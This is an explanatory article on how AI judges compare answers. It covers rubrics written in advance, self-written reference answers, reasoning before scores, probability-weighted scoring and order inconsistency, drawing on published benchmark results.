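One task in RubricBench asks for generic Java code that converts SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, another database system, and handles "all the cases". A short program can't realistically do this because the two systems work too differently. The human rubric requires an answer to include a statement of this limit, a definition of which queries it supports, and code for those queries.

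The model-written rubric treats "all the cases" as a requirement. It also requires particular software libraries and a programming pattern that the user didn't ask for. Answer A is a partial converter that claims to handle everything, while answer B explains the problem and offers code for a limited set of queries. A judge using the human rubric chooses B, but a judge using the model-written rubric fails B for being incomplete and chooses A.

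This error doesn't depend on the order of the answers. A judge that follows the bad rubric faithfully in both orders will choose A each time, so its verdicts will look perfectly stable in a swap test.

In a similar case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, but the model-written rubric is based on the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total scores higher.

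The problem is worst where the right response is a refusal. In one case, the model-written rubric required the inappropriate details that the user had requested, so a refusal failed. Gemini-3-Flash judged 25.3% of the safety pairs correctly with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones.

### When the judge ignores a good rubric

Accuracy reached only about 85% even with human rubrics. Part of the remaining error reflects real disagreement about which answer is better, but Zhang and colleagues also found judges that identified a failed requirement and then did not count it in their verdicts.

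In one example, a user needs a function that places planets at a safe distance from each other, and the rubric requires a complete replacement that the user can paste into a program. Answer A provides the whole function, but B provides only a fragment. The judge notes that B fails this requirement, yet chooses B anyway because it explains the problem better.

In another example, the answer must be a screenplay and name a real quarterback from the NFL, the American professional football league. Answer A is a screenplay about a fictional player. Answer B names a real player but puts him in college football, and it is not a screenplay. The judge notes that both fail the NFL requirement. It then treats that essential requirement as one point among several, choosing A because it satisfies four of the five items.

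A rubric can also fail to separate the answers. When two answers about drinking water both met every item, the judge picked a winner by how well the advice fitted healthy drinking habits, a standard that was not in the rubric. The procedure was supposed to prevent the judge from choosing a criterion after seeing the answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking the essential requirements and giving explicit weights. A rule for ties would also help.

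### Training a judge to plan

If models write poor plans when prompted, training might improve the plans. Saha and colleagues tried this with EvalPlanner, which they built from 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

They needed pairs of answers in which they already knew the better one. For general requests, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse one for the original. For mathematics problems, the worse answer was one that reached the wrong result. This gave about 22,000 pairs without new human labels.

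For each task, the model wrote five plans from the task alone. It then carried out each plan eight times, four times with the answers in each order, to produce 40 complete records. A record counted as correct if its verdict picked the better answer. The model first trained on a sample of correct records, then went through two rounds of direct preference optimisation, which raised the probability of correct records relative to incorrect ones.

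In the paper's formula for these pairs, the correct and incorrect records share a plan and differ only in how the model carried it out. The probability of the plan cancels out of the comparison, so this stage probably teaches execution more than planning. The first stage can still favour better plans, because it uses only records that reached the right verdict.

Training raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 84.0% to 93.9% on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing judges. The other three benchmarks are more relevant to stability because a verdict counts as correct only if the judge chooses the better answer whichever answer comes first. The table gives results for the version built on Llama 3.3.

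| Benchmark | What the pairs test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBenchEval | Whether an answer meets explicit constraints | 52.2 | 65.4 |
| RM-Bench | Small errors and misleading style | 69.5 | 82.1 |
| JudgeBench | Difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding | 48.6 | 56.6 |

These gains could come from fewer flips, fewer stable errors, or both, and the scores do not separate them. The training also included every pair in both orders to make verdicts consistent, so any improvement in stability may not come from the plan.

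A smaller experiment on RewardBench gives some idea of what the plan contributed. Training the model to give only a verdict raised accuracy from 84.0% to 86.2%, and training it on correct records with plans raised it to 86.8%, only 0.6 points more. Preference optimisation then raised accuracy to 90.5%, but the experiment did not include a judge with the same optimisation and no plan. The format of the plan mattered more, with accuracy at 86.8% when the model chose the format and 83.9%, no better than before training, when the plan had to be a list of criteria.

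The trained judge also departs from the ideal formula because it writes the plan and the verdict in one reply to a prompt that already contains both answers. The answers and their order could therefore influence the plan. The first plans in its training data came from the task alone, which may teach the judge to plan without using the answers but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Planning without training

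Huang, Wu and colleagues tested a simpler method, PlanJudge, in *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (ACL 2026). It uses only prompts and keeps the answers out of the planning step. They wanted to correct a weakness in reasoning models, which judged more accurately than non-reasoning models overall but were more easily swayed by length and apparent detail. On BiasBench, a set of 80 pairs designed to expose such biases, DeepSeek-R1 was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 81.25% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

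Huang and colleagues tried three sources for the plan: guidance they wrote by hand for each type of problem, a plan the judge wrote from the question, and a combination of the two. The table shows accuracy on BiasBench.

| Judge | No plan | Hand-written | Self-written | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.25 | 92.11 | 81.25 | 98.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 65.00 | 75.00 | 81.25 | 97.50 |
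| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.50 | 87.50 | 75.00 | 93.59 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 67.50 | 82.50 | 83.75 | 95.00 |

Self-written plans helped both reasoning models by 16.25 points, made no difference to DeepSeek-V3 and made Qwen2.5-32B worse. The test had only 80 pairs, so each verdict is worth 1.25 points, but the gains for the reasoning models are too large to dismiss. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge notices that an attractive answer fails to follow the instructions, self-written plans helped all four judges by 1.6 to 3.5 points.

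The largest gains all depended on human guidance, which fits the results from RubricBench. However, some of that guidance may be too specific to the benchmark. For chat questions on RewardBench, it describes the worse answer as "typically brief", which helps a judge predict the benchmark's labels but could mislead it elsewhere. The prompt for applying the plan also includes an instruction to ignore length, and the experiment does not separate its effect from the plan's.

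PlanJudge's prompt includes an instruction to avoid position bias, but Huang and colleagues did not swap the order of the answers to test whether the instruction worked. They list consistency as a question for future work. Their results support planning as a defence against misleading surface features, but do not show how it affects position bias.

### Whether good criteria depend on seeing answers

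Some researchers doubt that anyone can write good criteria from the task alone. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners set up automatic evaluations of model outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading made them revise their criteria and add new ones. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. If they are right, a rubric fixed before anyone reads the answers will often leave out something important.

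Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this view in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. They had two models judge pairs of answers with no rubric, with a rubric written from the task alone, and with a rubric written after reading eight sample answers. They also tested their own method, recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), which starts from sample answers too. The pairs came from JudgeBench and from PPE, a set of human preferences from a public chatbot comparison site.

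| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| From the task alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| From the task and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the task alone lowered the judge's accuracy by 10 to 16 points in every setting. Writing them with sample answers in view recovered most or all of that loss, but in three of the four settings the judge was still slightly less accurate than with no rubric. Seeing answers helped mainly as a starting point for further work on the criteria.

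RRD refines its criteria in a loop. If more than two of the eight sample answers satisfy a criterion, a model breaks it into narrower ones, since a criterion that most answers satisfy can't show which is best. RRD then discards criteria that favour answers from a weak model over those from a strong one, and criteria that repeat others. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 items to about 20.

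Finally, RRD reduces the influence of criteria whose scores tend to rise and fall together. Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the chance of a wrong verdict. In the simple case of m equally informative and equally weighted criteria, with correlation ρ between the errors of any two, the bound depends on

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

which can be read as the number of independent criteria that the rubric is worth. If ρ is 0.5, ten criteria are worth about 1.8 independent ones and twenty are worth about 1.9. Doubling the length of such a rubric adds almost nothing, which may help explain why sampling more rubrics did not help on RubricBench.

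This evidence is fairly easy to reconcile with commit-then-judge, because the rubric was based on sample answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, not on the two candidate answers that the judge later compared. The model writing the rubric could learn what answers to the task tend to get wrong without favouring either candidate, and the order of the candidates could not affect the rubric.

Sample answers don't solve the problem on misleading pairs, though. When Sun and colleagues tested RRD on RubricBench with GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 57.6%, compared with 59.0% for a simple self-written rubric and 55.2% for no rubric. This may be because RRD relies on the stronger model's answers being better. If all the sample answers attempt the impossible SQL converter, for example, comparing them is unlikely to produce a criterion that rewards admitting that the task can't be done.

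In *Rubricon* (October 2026), Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues try to find such gaps deliberately. Their method drafts five rubrics from the task and sample answers from a strong model, and keeps the one that best separates strong-model answers from weak-model answers. A model then writes a deliberately bad answer whose faults the rubric might miss, and another that satisfies every item. A separate reviewer, which sees only the task and one of these answers, looks for faults and omissions, and its findings become new criteria. A last step removes criteria that favour the weaker model or that an evasive answer could satisfy. Across five benchmarks, Tkachenko and colleagues report 9% better alignment with experts than the best competing method. Most of that evidence concerns how rubrics rank answers compared with expert rubrics, not whether verdicts stay the same after a swap.

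### Learning criteria from earlier comparisons

A system can also learn criteria from pairs of answers that people have already judged. Sun and colleagues built a bank of criteria from about 36,600 such human preferences. For each pair, a model proposed criteria that would separate the preferred answer from the other. The method then learned how much weight to give each criterion and which tasks it suited, and it added criteria for pairs it still judged wrongly or got right only narrowly. For a new task, the system selects six criteria from the bank before reading the answers, using only the task, and the judge then applies them.

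With this bank of criteria, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% as a judge on RubricBench, almost the same as the 83.1% with human rubrics. Four other judges scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with the same bank. Weighting all the criteria equally reduced accuracy to 64.3%. Asking a model what makes a good answer, instead of what separates the two answers, lowered accuracy by 9.3 points.

The result shows that criteria fixed before the judge reads the answers can be very good, provided they draw on earlier answers. It may not transfer equally well everywhere, because the training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the bank may still have learned the preferences of the same group of annotators. The bank also made different mistakes from the human rubrics. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a personal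 statement, and the learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over the rewritten text because none of them covered whether the answer had done the task.

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they extracted reusable criteria from preference pairs. A criterion can describe a real difference between two answers without indicating which is better. For example, answers often differ in length, but the longer one may win only about half the time. Keeping only criteria that usually favoured the preferred answer raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

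### Verdicts that the rubric alone can predict

All these methods assume that the judge compares each answer with the criteria. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues tested that assumption in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026). They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by clinicians. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, marked whether answers from four models met each rubric item. They then tested whether a separate classifier could predict those marks from the text of the item alone.

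Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%. This measure averages the success rates for passes and failures, so always guessing the more common mark scores 50%. This result could occur even if the judge used the answers, because some requirements are harder to meet than others, and an item that requires a rare detail will usually fail whichever model answers.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In the first, a model wrote one answer meant to satisfy an item and another meant to violate it. Across 493 such pairs, the judge passed the first and failed the second only 37.7% of the time. It gave both the same mark in 44% of cases, and failed the first and passed the second in 18%. In the second test, they kept the answer but reversed the meaning of the item, which should reverse the mark. The mark changed in only 16.8% of cases for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers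 from Llama.

Another small model wrote the altered texts, so some may not have created the intended contrast, even though the researchers inspected them by hand. A judge of this size is also far weaker than current ones, so the exact rates probably do not apply to a model such as GPT-5.4. The test would still be useful for any judge that works from a rubric, because it shows whether changing the answer changes the result.

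Bagaria and colleagues studied answers one at a time. In pairwise judging, a judge that reacts to the wording of a criterion would tend to pass or fail both answers together. The answers would then tie on the rubric, and the judge would have to choose on some other basis, possibly the order of the answers.

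## Solving the task before reading the candidate answers

Instead of writing criteria, a judge can write its own answer. In the first call, it receives only the question and writes a solution. In the second call, it receives the question, the candidate answers and its own solution, which the prompt presents as a reference answer, and compares the candidates with that reference. As with a rubric written from the task alone, the candidates' order and labels cannot affect this record. However, the record is not locked, because the judge may still treat the reference as wrong after seeing the candidates.

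### How wrong answers mislead a judge that can solve the problem

The method dates from 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues noticed in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 misgraded arithmetic it could do. In one example, a customer buys five books at 20 dollars, three at 30 and two at 45, for a total of 280 dollars. Answer A gives 115 and answer B gives 295. As the judge, GPT-4 worked out the correct subtotals of 100, 90 and 90, but added them up to 295 and declared B correct. It answered 280 when given only the question.

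Zheng and colleagues then compared three prompts on ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 judged answers from two small models in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts per prompt. They counted a verdict as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

| Prompt | What the judge does | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Compares the answers and explains briefly | 14 of 20 |
| Reasoning | Solves the question first, with the answers already in the prompt | 6 of 20 |
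| Reference-guided | Solves the question in a separate call, then compares | 3 of 20 |

The reasoning prompt includes an instruction to solve the question independently, but GPT-4 often repeated a candidate's mistake in its own working. Solving the question in a separate call, before the judge sees the candidate answers, prevents this. However, the two approaches differed by only three verdicts on ten questions, which is weak evidence that the separation itself matters.

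Later judges have the same weakness. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models grade single answers from three weaker models as correct or incorrect. On MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects, the share of answers each judge marked correct exceeded the true share by 11 to 22 percentage points. Even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% when grading wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves.

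### When the judge's own solution is wrong

A reference helps only if it is right, and many of the original ones were not. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the references GPT-4 had written for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, calculated an area of zero and concluded that the points lie on a line. The true area is 3, so a judge that follows this reference will mark every correct answer wrong.

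Krumdick and colleagues corrected these references and added 160 business and finance questions with solutions by human experts. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators graded each answer. Removing unclear cases left 1,036 graded answers. Five of the six models then judged these answers with no reference, a reference they had written themselves, or the human reference.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

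κ = 1 − (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce. A κ of 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance would produce 50% agreement, a κ of 0.24 corresponds to 62% and a κ of 0.67 to about 84%.

The table gives κ for four of the judges when they graded one answer at a time. It separates the questions each judge could answer from those it could not.

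| Judge | Could answer: none | Self-written | Human | Could not answer: none | Self-written | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Human references helped most on questions that the judge could not answer. Self-written references made little difference in either group of questions, those the judge could answer and those it could not. This may be because the judges already reasoned before each verdict and each verdict was the majority of five attempts, leaving less for a separate solution to add. Across all questions, however, self-written references raised κ from 0.42 to 0.53 for Llama and from 0.27 to 0.47 for Phi 4. The overall κ can rise more than the κ of either group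 because it is not an average of the two.

The contrast was sharper in pairwise judging, where each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer. When GPT-4o used its own solution as the reference, it reached a κ of 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.14 on the rest. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, agreed with people better when given human references than GPT-4o did with self-written ones.

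Krumdick and colleagues also edited the human references to reach a wrong result while keeping their style. The judges then rejected many correct answers, though they seldom accepted incorrect ones. References taken at random from other questions did not have this effect, so a plausible but wrong reference was worse than an irrelevant one or none. In a few cases the judge detected the error and still graded the answer correctly.

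Whether the reference was correct mattered much more than who wrote it. GPT-4o solutions that people had confirmed were correct worked about as well as human ones, so people could check references instead of writing them. The annotators had seen the human references when they graded the answers, which may slightly inflate their agreement with judges that used the same references. But the questions had clear answers, so this probably explains little of the gain.

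A self-written reference also made judges more lenient towards wrong answers from their own model. One would expect this if the model makes the same mistake in both the reference and the candidate answer.

The judges in this experiment date from 2024, and current models would solve more of the questions. The problem would then move to harder questions, where a judge is most likely to be grading answers it could not have produced.

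### How often the judge needs to be right

A small example shows when a self-written reference is worth having. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and its own solution is right 80% of the time. The judge always picks the candidate that matches its solution, and picks by position if neither matches. When its solution is wrong, the incorrect candidate makes the same mistake a quarter of the time.

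| Judge's solution | Pairs | Result | Contribution to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | Correct in both orders | 80 |
| Wrong, and the incorrect candidate matches it | 5 | Wrong in both orders | 0 |
| Wrong, and neither candidate matches it | 15 | Flips | 7.5 |

Agreement is 87.5% and order inconsistency is 15%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the judge does without a reference:

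- **A judge that candidates easily mislead.** Suppose it is right on 75% of the pairs whose question it can solve and 60% of the others, or 72% overall. The reference adds 15.5 points, even though agreement on the 20 unsolved questions falls from 60% to 37.5%.
- **A judge that candidates rarely mislead.** Suppose it is right on 95% of the pairs whose question it can solve and 60% of the others, or 88% overall. The reference now lowers agreement by half a point.

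The reference protects the judge from misleading answers to questions it can solve, but causes more errors on questions it can't. The first judge benefits overall if it can solve more than about 47% of the questions, while the second must solve more than about 82% to benefit.

If the incorrect candidate repeats the judge's mistake three-quarters of the time, 15 pairs are wrong in both orders and only 5 flip. Order inconsistency falls from 15% to 5%, but agreement also falls, from 87.5% to 82.5%. The judge and the candidate are most likely to share mistakes when they are similar models.

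Lin and colleagues found such a threshold on MMLU Pro, where a self-written reference beat ordinary step-by-step judging once the judge could answer more than half the questions. They expect the threshold to differ between datasets. They also measured the correlation between solving a question and judging an answer to it correctly, controlling for whether the candidate answer was correct. This correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset under ordinary judging. It exceeded 0.5 in 22 of them with self-written references. A model's score on a set of questions is therefore a better guide to how well it will judge answers to them when it writes its own references first. Lin and colleagues tested only pointwise judging, not pairwise judging.

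### Whether judges follow the reference

Real judges do not always follow a reference as the example assumes. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with different answers and found that judges often did not grade against the replacement. One judge marked "Lando Norris" as incorrect although it matched the new reference. Judges failed more often when the reference contradicted their strong prior knowledge, and standard changes to the prompt helped only to a limited extent.

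This resistance can protect a verdict when someone else supplies a wrong reference. It probably protects less when the judge wrote the wrong reference itself, because the judge would have to correct the same error that produced the reference.

A reference can also be right but incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compared 624 answers with references were too lenient on 5 and too strict on 66, mostly because the references did not cover every acceptable answer. A match with the reference was therefore much stronger evidence than a mismatch. For 26 answers that annotators considered correct but that were labelled wrong based on the references, judges given only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges given retrieved facts instead gave 0.65 to 0.78.

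References are harder to use on open-ended tasks, because a good answer may look nothing like the reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) attributes the modest gains from earlier methods to prompts that supplied a reference but gave little guidance on how to use it. In one of the paper's prompts, the judge chooses the candidate that is closer to the reference in quality and content while still doing what the user asked. In another, RefMatch, the judge mainly chooses the candidate that is more like the reference in meaning and style. If the judge had written the reference itself, RefMatch would make the judge's own way of answering the standard.

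### What happens when the answers swap places

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, measured order inconsistency when judges first wrote their own reference answers. They used the 419 pairs of LLMBar, the instruction-following test on which self-written plans helped all four judges. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, with the same general judging rules, and had to choose a winner. The table compares results without and with the reference, averaged over the benchmark's five parts. The last column is 100 minus accuracy minus half the order inconsistency.

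| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Order inconsistency (%) | Wrong in both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.7 → 85.2 | 8.2 → 10.2 | 12 → 10 |
| PaLM 2 | 68.8 → 70.1 | 26.3 → 27.3 | 18 → 16 |
| Falcon 180B | 55.9 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 70.8 | 15 → 10 |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | 49.2 → 51.0 | 43.9 → 54.9 | 29 → 22 |
| Llama 2 70B | 45.8 → 48.5 | 26.6 → 37.7 | 41 → 33 |
| ChatGPT, June 2023 | 40.8 → 41.6 | 36.7 → 40.1 | 41 → 38 |

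The reference raised accuracy for five of the six judges but made all six less consistent. This is partly because the judges went from wrong in both orders to right in one on some pairs, which raises accuracy but lowers consistency. Such pairs account for most of GPT-4's gain in accuracy, since its share of pairs right in both orders rose by only about half a point. That share fell for four of the judges, so the reference also turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones.

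Most LLMBar pairs are adversarial: Zeng and colleagues chose them because they fooled earlier judges. On many such pairs, a judge makes the same error in both orders, and a reference can make it inconsistent by changing only one of the two verdicts. On the 100 pairs that are more natural, order inconsistency fell from 5% to 3% for GPT-4 and from 20% to 17% for PaLM 2, but rose for the other four judges.

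These judges are several generations old, and instruction-following tasks have many acceptable answers. A reference may stabilise verdicts more on mathematics questions, where a candidate either matches the result or does not. Krumdick and colleagues judged pairs of answers to such questions in both orders, but they counted a changed verdict as a tie, so their agreement figures do not show how many verdicts flipped.

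## Writing the reasoning before the score

A judge can write a rubric or a reference answer before it sees the candidate answers. To reason about the candidates, however, it has to see them, along with their order and any labels. The designer can still choose whether the judge writes that reasoning before or after the score.

### Why the order of the output matters

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. Given a prompt x, a judge that writes its reasons r before its score s draws the reasons from Pr(r | x) and then the score from Pr(s | x, r). A judge that writes the score first draws it from Pr(s | x) and then draws the reasons from Pr(r | x, s), so it is explaining a score that it can no longer change.

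Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, tested the difference on models that are now several generations old. They had four GPT models rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues with faults such as repetition and contradiction. Each set was rated from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The table gives mean ratings for three of the models in one output format.

| Judge | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
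|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

The older GPT-4 gave similar reasons in both orders, but its mean rating rose from 3.26 to 5.34 when the reasons came first. The prompt included a rule to give more weight to the number of issues than to their impact, and a judge can count issues more easily once it has listed them. When Chen and colleagues removed this rule and four others, the ratings differed less between the two orders. The newer GPT-4's ratings hardly changed with the order.

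A harsher score isn't necessarily better. The experiment included no human ratings, so it can't show whether 3.26 or 5.34 was closer to the score people would give. If every set of dialogues scored two points higher, their ranking would not change.

In the first two columns, the newer GPT-4 gave 7.69 when it had to add reasons after the score and 6.74 when it did not. Reasons written after a score cannot influence it, so the request for them in the prompt seems to have changed the rating by itself. Any comparison of output formats is therefore also a comparison of prompts.

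A current model seems less sensitive to the format. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had Qwen3.5-397B label the stance taken in 300 conversations, then repeated the task with a prompt that required evidence and a rationale before the verdict. Of the 299 conversations with valid verdicts in both runs, 275 (92.0%) kept the same label, and the other 24 changed in no particular direction. Rerunning the original prompt might also have changed some of those 24 labels.

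Weaker judges seem to depend more on writing an explanation before the verdict. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed this step, judgments generally became less consistent. On the harder of its two test sets, Qwen3-30B became much less stable, while a few of the strongest models, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed as stable or improved slightly.

### Averaging over the possible scores

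Just before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible digit. Most systems keep only the digit that the judge writes, which is usually the most likely one. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.1 |

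The most likely scores tie, but the means put A ahead. The judge has a slight preference for A that the printed digits hide.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, built a scoring method on this idea. If the possible scores are s₁ to sₙ and the judge gives each a probability p(sᵢ), the final score is

score = Σ p(sᵢ) · sᵢ.

They had noticed that judges tended to give most texts the same score, such as 3 on a five-point scale. Judges also gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties.

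G-Eval also uses a written record, a short list of evaluation steps that the model writes from the task and the definition of a criterion, such as coherence. The prompt for each summary then contains the same steps, along with the article, the summary and a form with room only for a score. The record is therefore a plan, like those that judges write from the task alone, rather than reasoning about the summary being scored.

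GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues sampled 20 scores for each text and used their frequencies instead. That is enough to detect fairly small differences. In the example above, the estimate of the 0.3 gap would have a standard error of about 0.13, so A would nearly always have the higher average.

On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with those ratings. The correlation was 0.502 without the weighting and 0.500 without the written steps, so each contributed little. Weighting helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

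Even a weighted score can leave out much of what a judge has computed about a text. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, ran two 27-billion-parameter models on SummEval with prompts in G-Eval's format. They recorded each model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) just before the rating. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the expert ratings from those activations.

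Gemma 3's own coherence scores agreed with the experts' scores at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.500, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The probe reached 0.681. Probes also did better than reported scores in most other cases, but not for Gemma's factual consistency scores.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe. It was trained on 1,280 summaries with expert ratings, so it could learn how the experts used the scale, while the judge had only a prompt. Haldar and colleagues also rounded the judge's weighted score to a whole number, which discards the fractions that G-Eval is meant to preserve.

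### How reasoning narrows the range of scores

Averaging helps only if the judge spreads its probability over several scores, and reasoning tends to remove that spread. *G-VEval* (2024), which adapts G-Eval to captions for images and videos, shows why. Write Rⱼ for each explanation that the judge might write. The probability of score i is then

p(i) = Σⱼ p(i | Rⱼ) · p(Rⱼ).

The overall probability of score i is an average over every explanation the judge could have written. Once the judge has written a particular explanation Rⱼ, the probability becomes p(i | Rⱼ).

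Suppose the explanation determines the score for answers A and B. For A, the judge has a 60% chance of focusing on a missing step and giving a 4, and a 40% chance of focusing on the clear structure and giving a 5. For B, the chances are 90% and 10%. The means over many runs are still 4.4 and 4.1, but in any single run the judge puts all its probability on one score, so the probability-weighted average is just that score.

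With one run per answer, A scores higher 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9), B scores higher 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.1), and they tie in the remaining 58%. If the judge always writes the more likely explanation, A and B always tie. The slight preference for A still exists, but the system would need to sample many explanations to detect it.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, call this effect sharpening. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models on RewardBench and MT-Bench, with and without a brief explanation before the judgment. When GPT-4o scored single answers on RewardBench, the explanation reduced the average standard deviation of its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.103 to 0.039. When GPT-4o chose the better of two answers, the figure fell from 0.065 to 0.002, where 0 would mean complete certainty.

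The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when judges scored each answer separately.

| Judge | Most likely score: explanation | Most likely score: none | Mean score: explanation | Mean score: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Removing the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points with the most likely score and 6.5 points with the mean score. Ties explain part of this difference. Without explanations, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean identified the better answer in 69% of those pairs.

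Wang, Zhang and Choi also had judges score both answers in a single prompt. Across both kinds of scoring, prompts that didn't ask for an explanation did better in 30 of 40 comparisons when the system used mean scores.

The result reversed when the judge only had to name the better answer. Explanations then improved accuracy for every model, except that GPT-4o scored 88.6% on RewardBench with an explanation and 90.5% without. On MT-Bench, Prometheus 2's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without an explanation. A small model seems to need to write out its reasoning to compare two texts, and the benefit of doing so outweighs the information lost to sharpening.

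Sharpening can make a judge's scores more stable without stronger evidence behind them. The judge may put nearly all its probability on one score because it has settled on one explanation, and it will then tend to repeat that score. If swapping the order of the answers leads it to a different explanation, it can put just as much probability on the opposite verdict.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that when four small models explained their reasoning before choosing between options, their choices generally became more deterministic, but the estimated position bias grew. The bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and went from 0.31 to −1.14 for Qwen 3 8B, whose preferred position reversed. The models were not judging answers, so the size of the effect may be different for judges.

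### Whether reasoning models are steadier judges

Brief explanations on request are a weak form of reasoning compared with what reasoning models write. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares judging with and without reasoning in the same model, since Qwen 3 models can run with their thinking mode on or off. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict after each change.

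| Change | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The answers swap places | 83.36 | 91.27 |
| The prompt adds that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.55 | 91.77 |
| The prompt names an author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.20 | 93.24 |
| The prompt gives an author's demographic group | 87.80 | 93.19 |
| The prompt adds an irrelevant story about an author | 89.19 | 93.76 |
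| The worse answer becomes longer | 73.86 | 83.48 |

Thinking cut order inconsistency from 16.6% to 8.7%. The largest gain was on RewardBench's reasoning tasks, where consistency after swapping the answers rose from 76.4% to 96.4%. On ordinary chat, consistency was 95.25% with or without thinking. Accuracy rose by 19 points on reasoning tasks and by one point on chat. This suggests that thinking made the judge more consistent mainly by helping it work out which answer was right, so fewer verdicts depended on the order of the answers.

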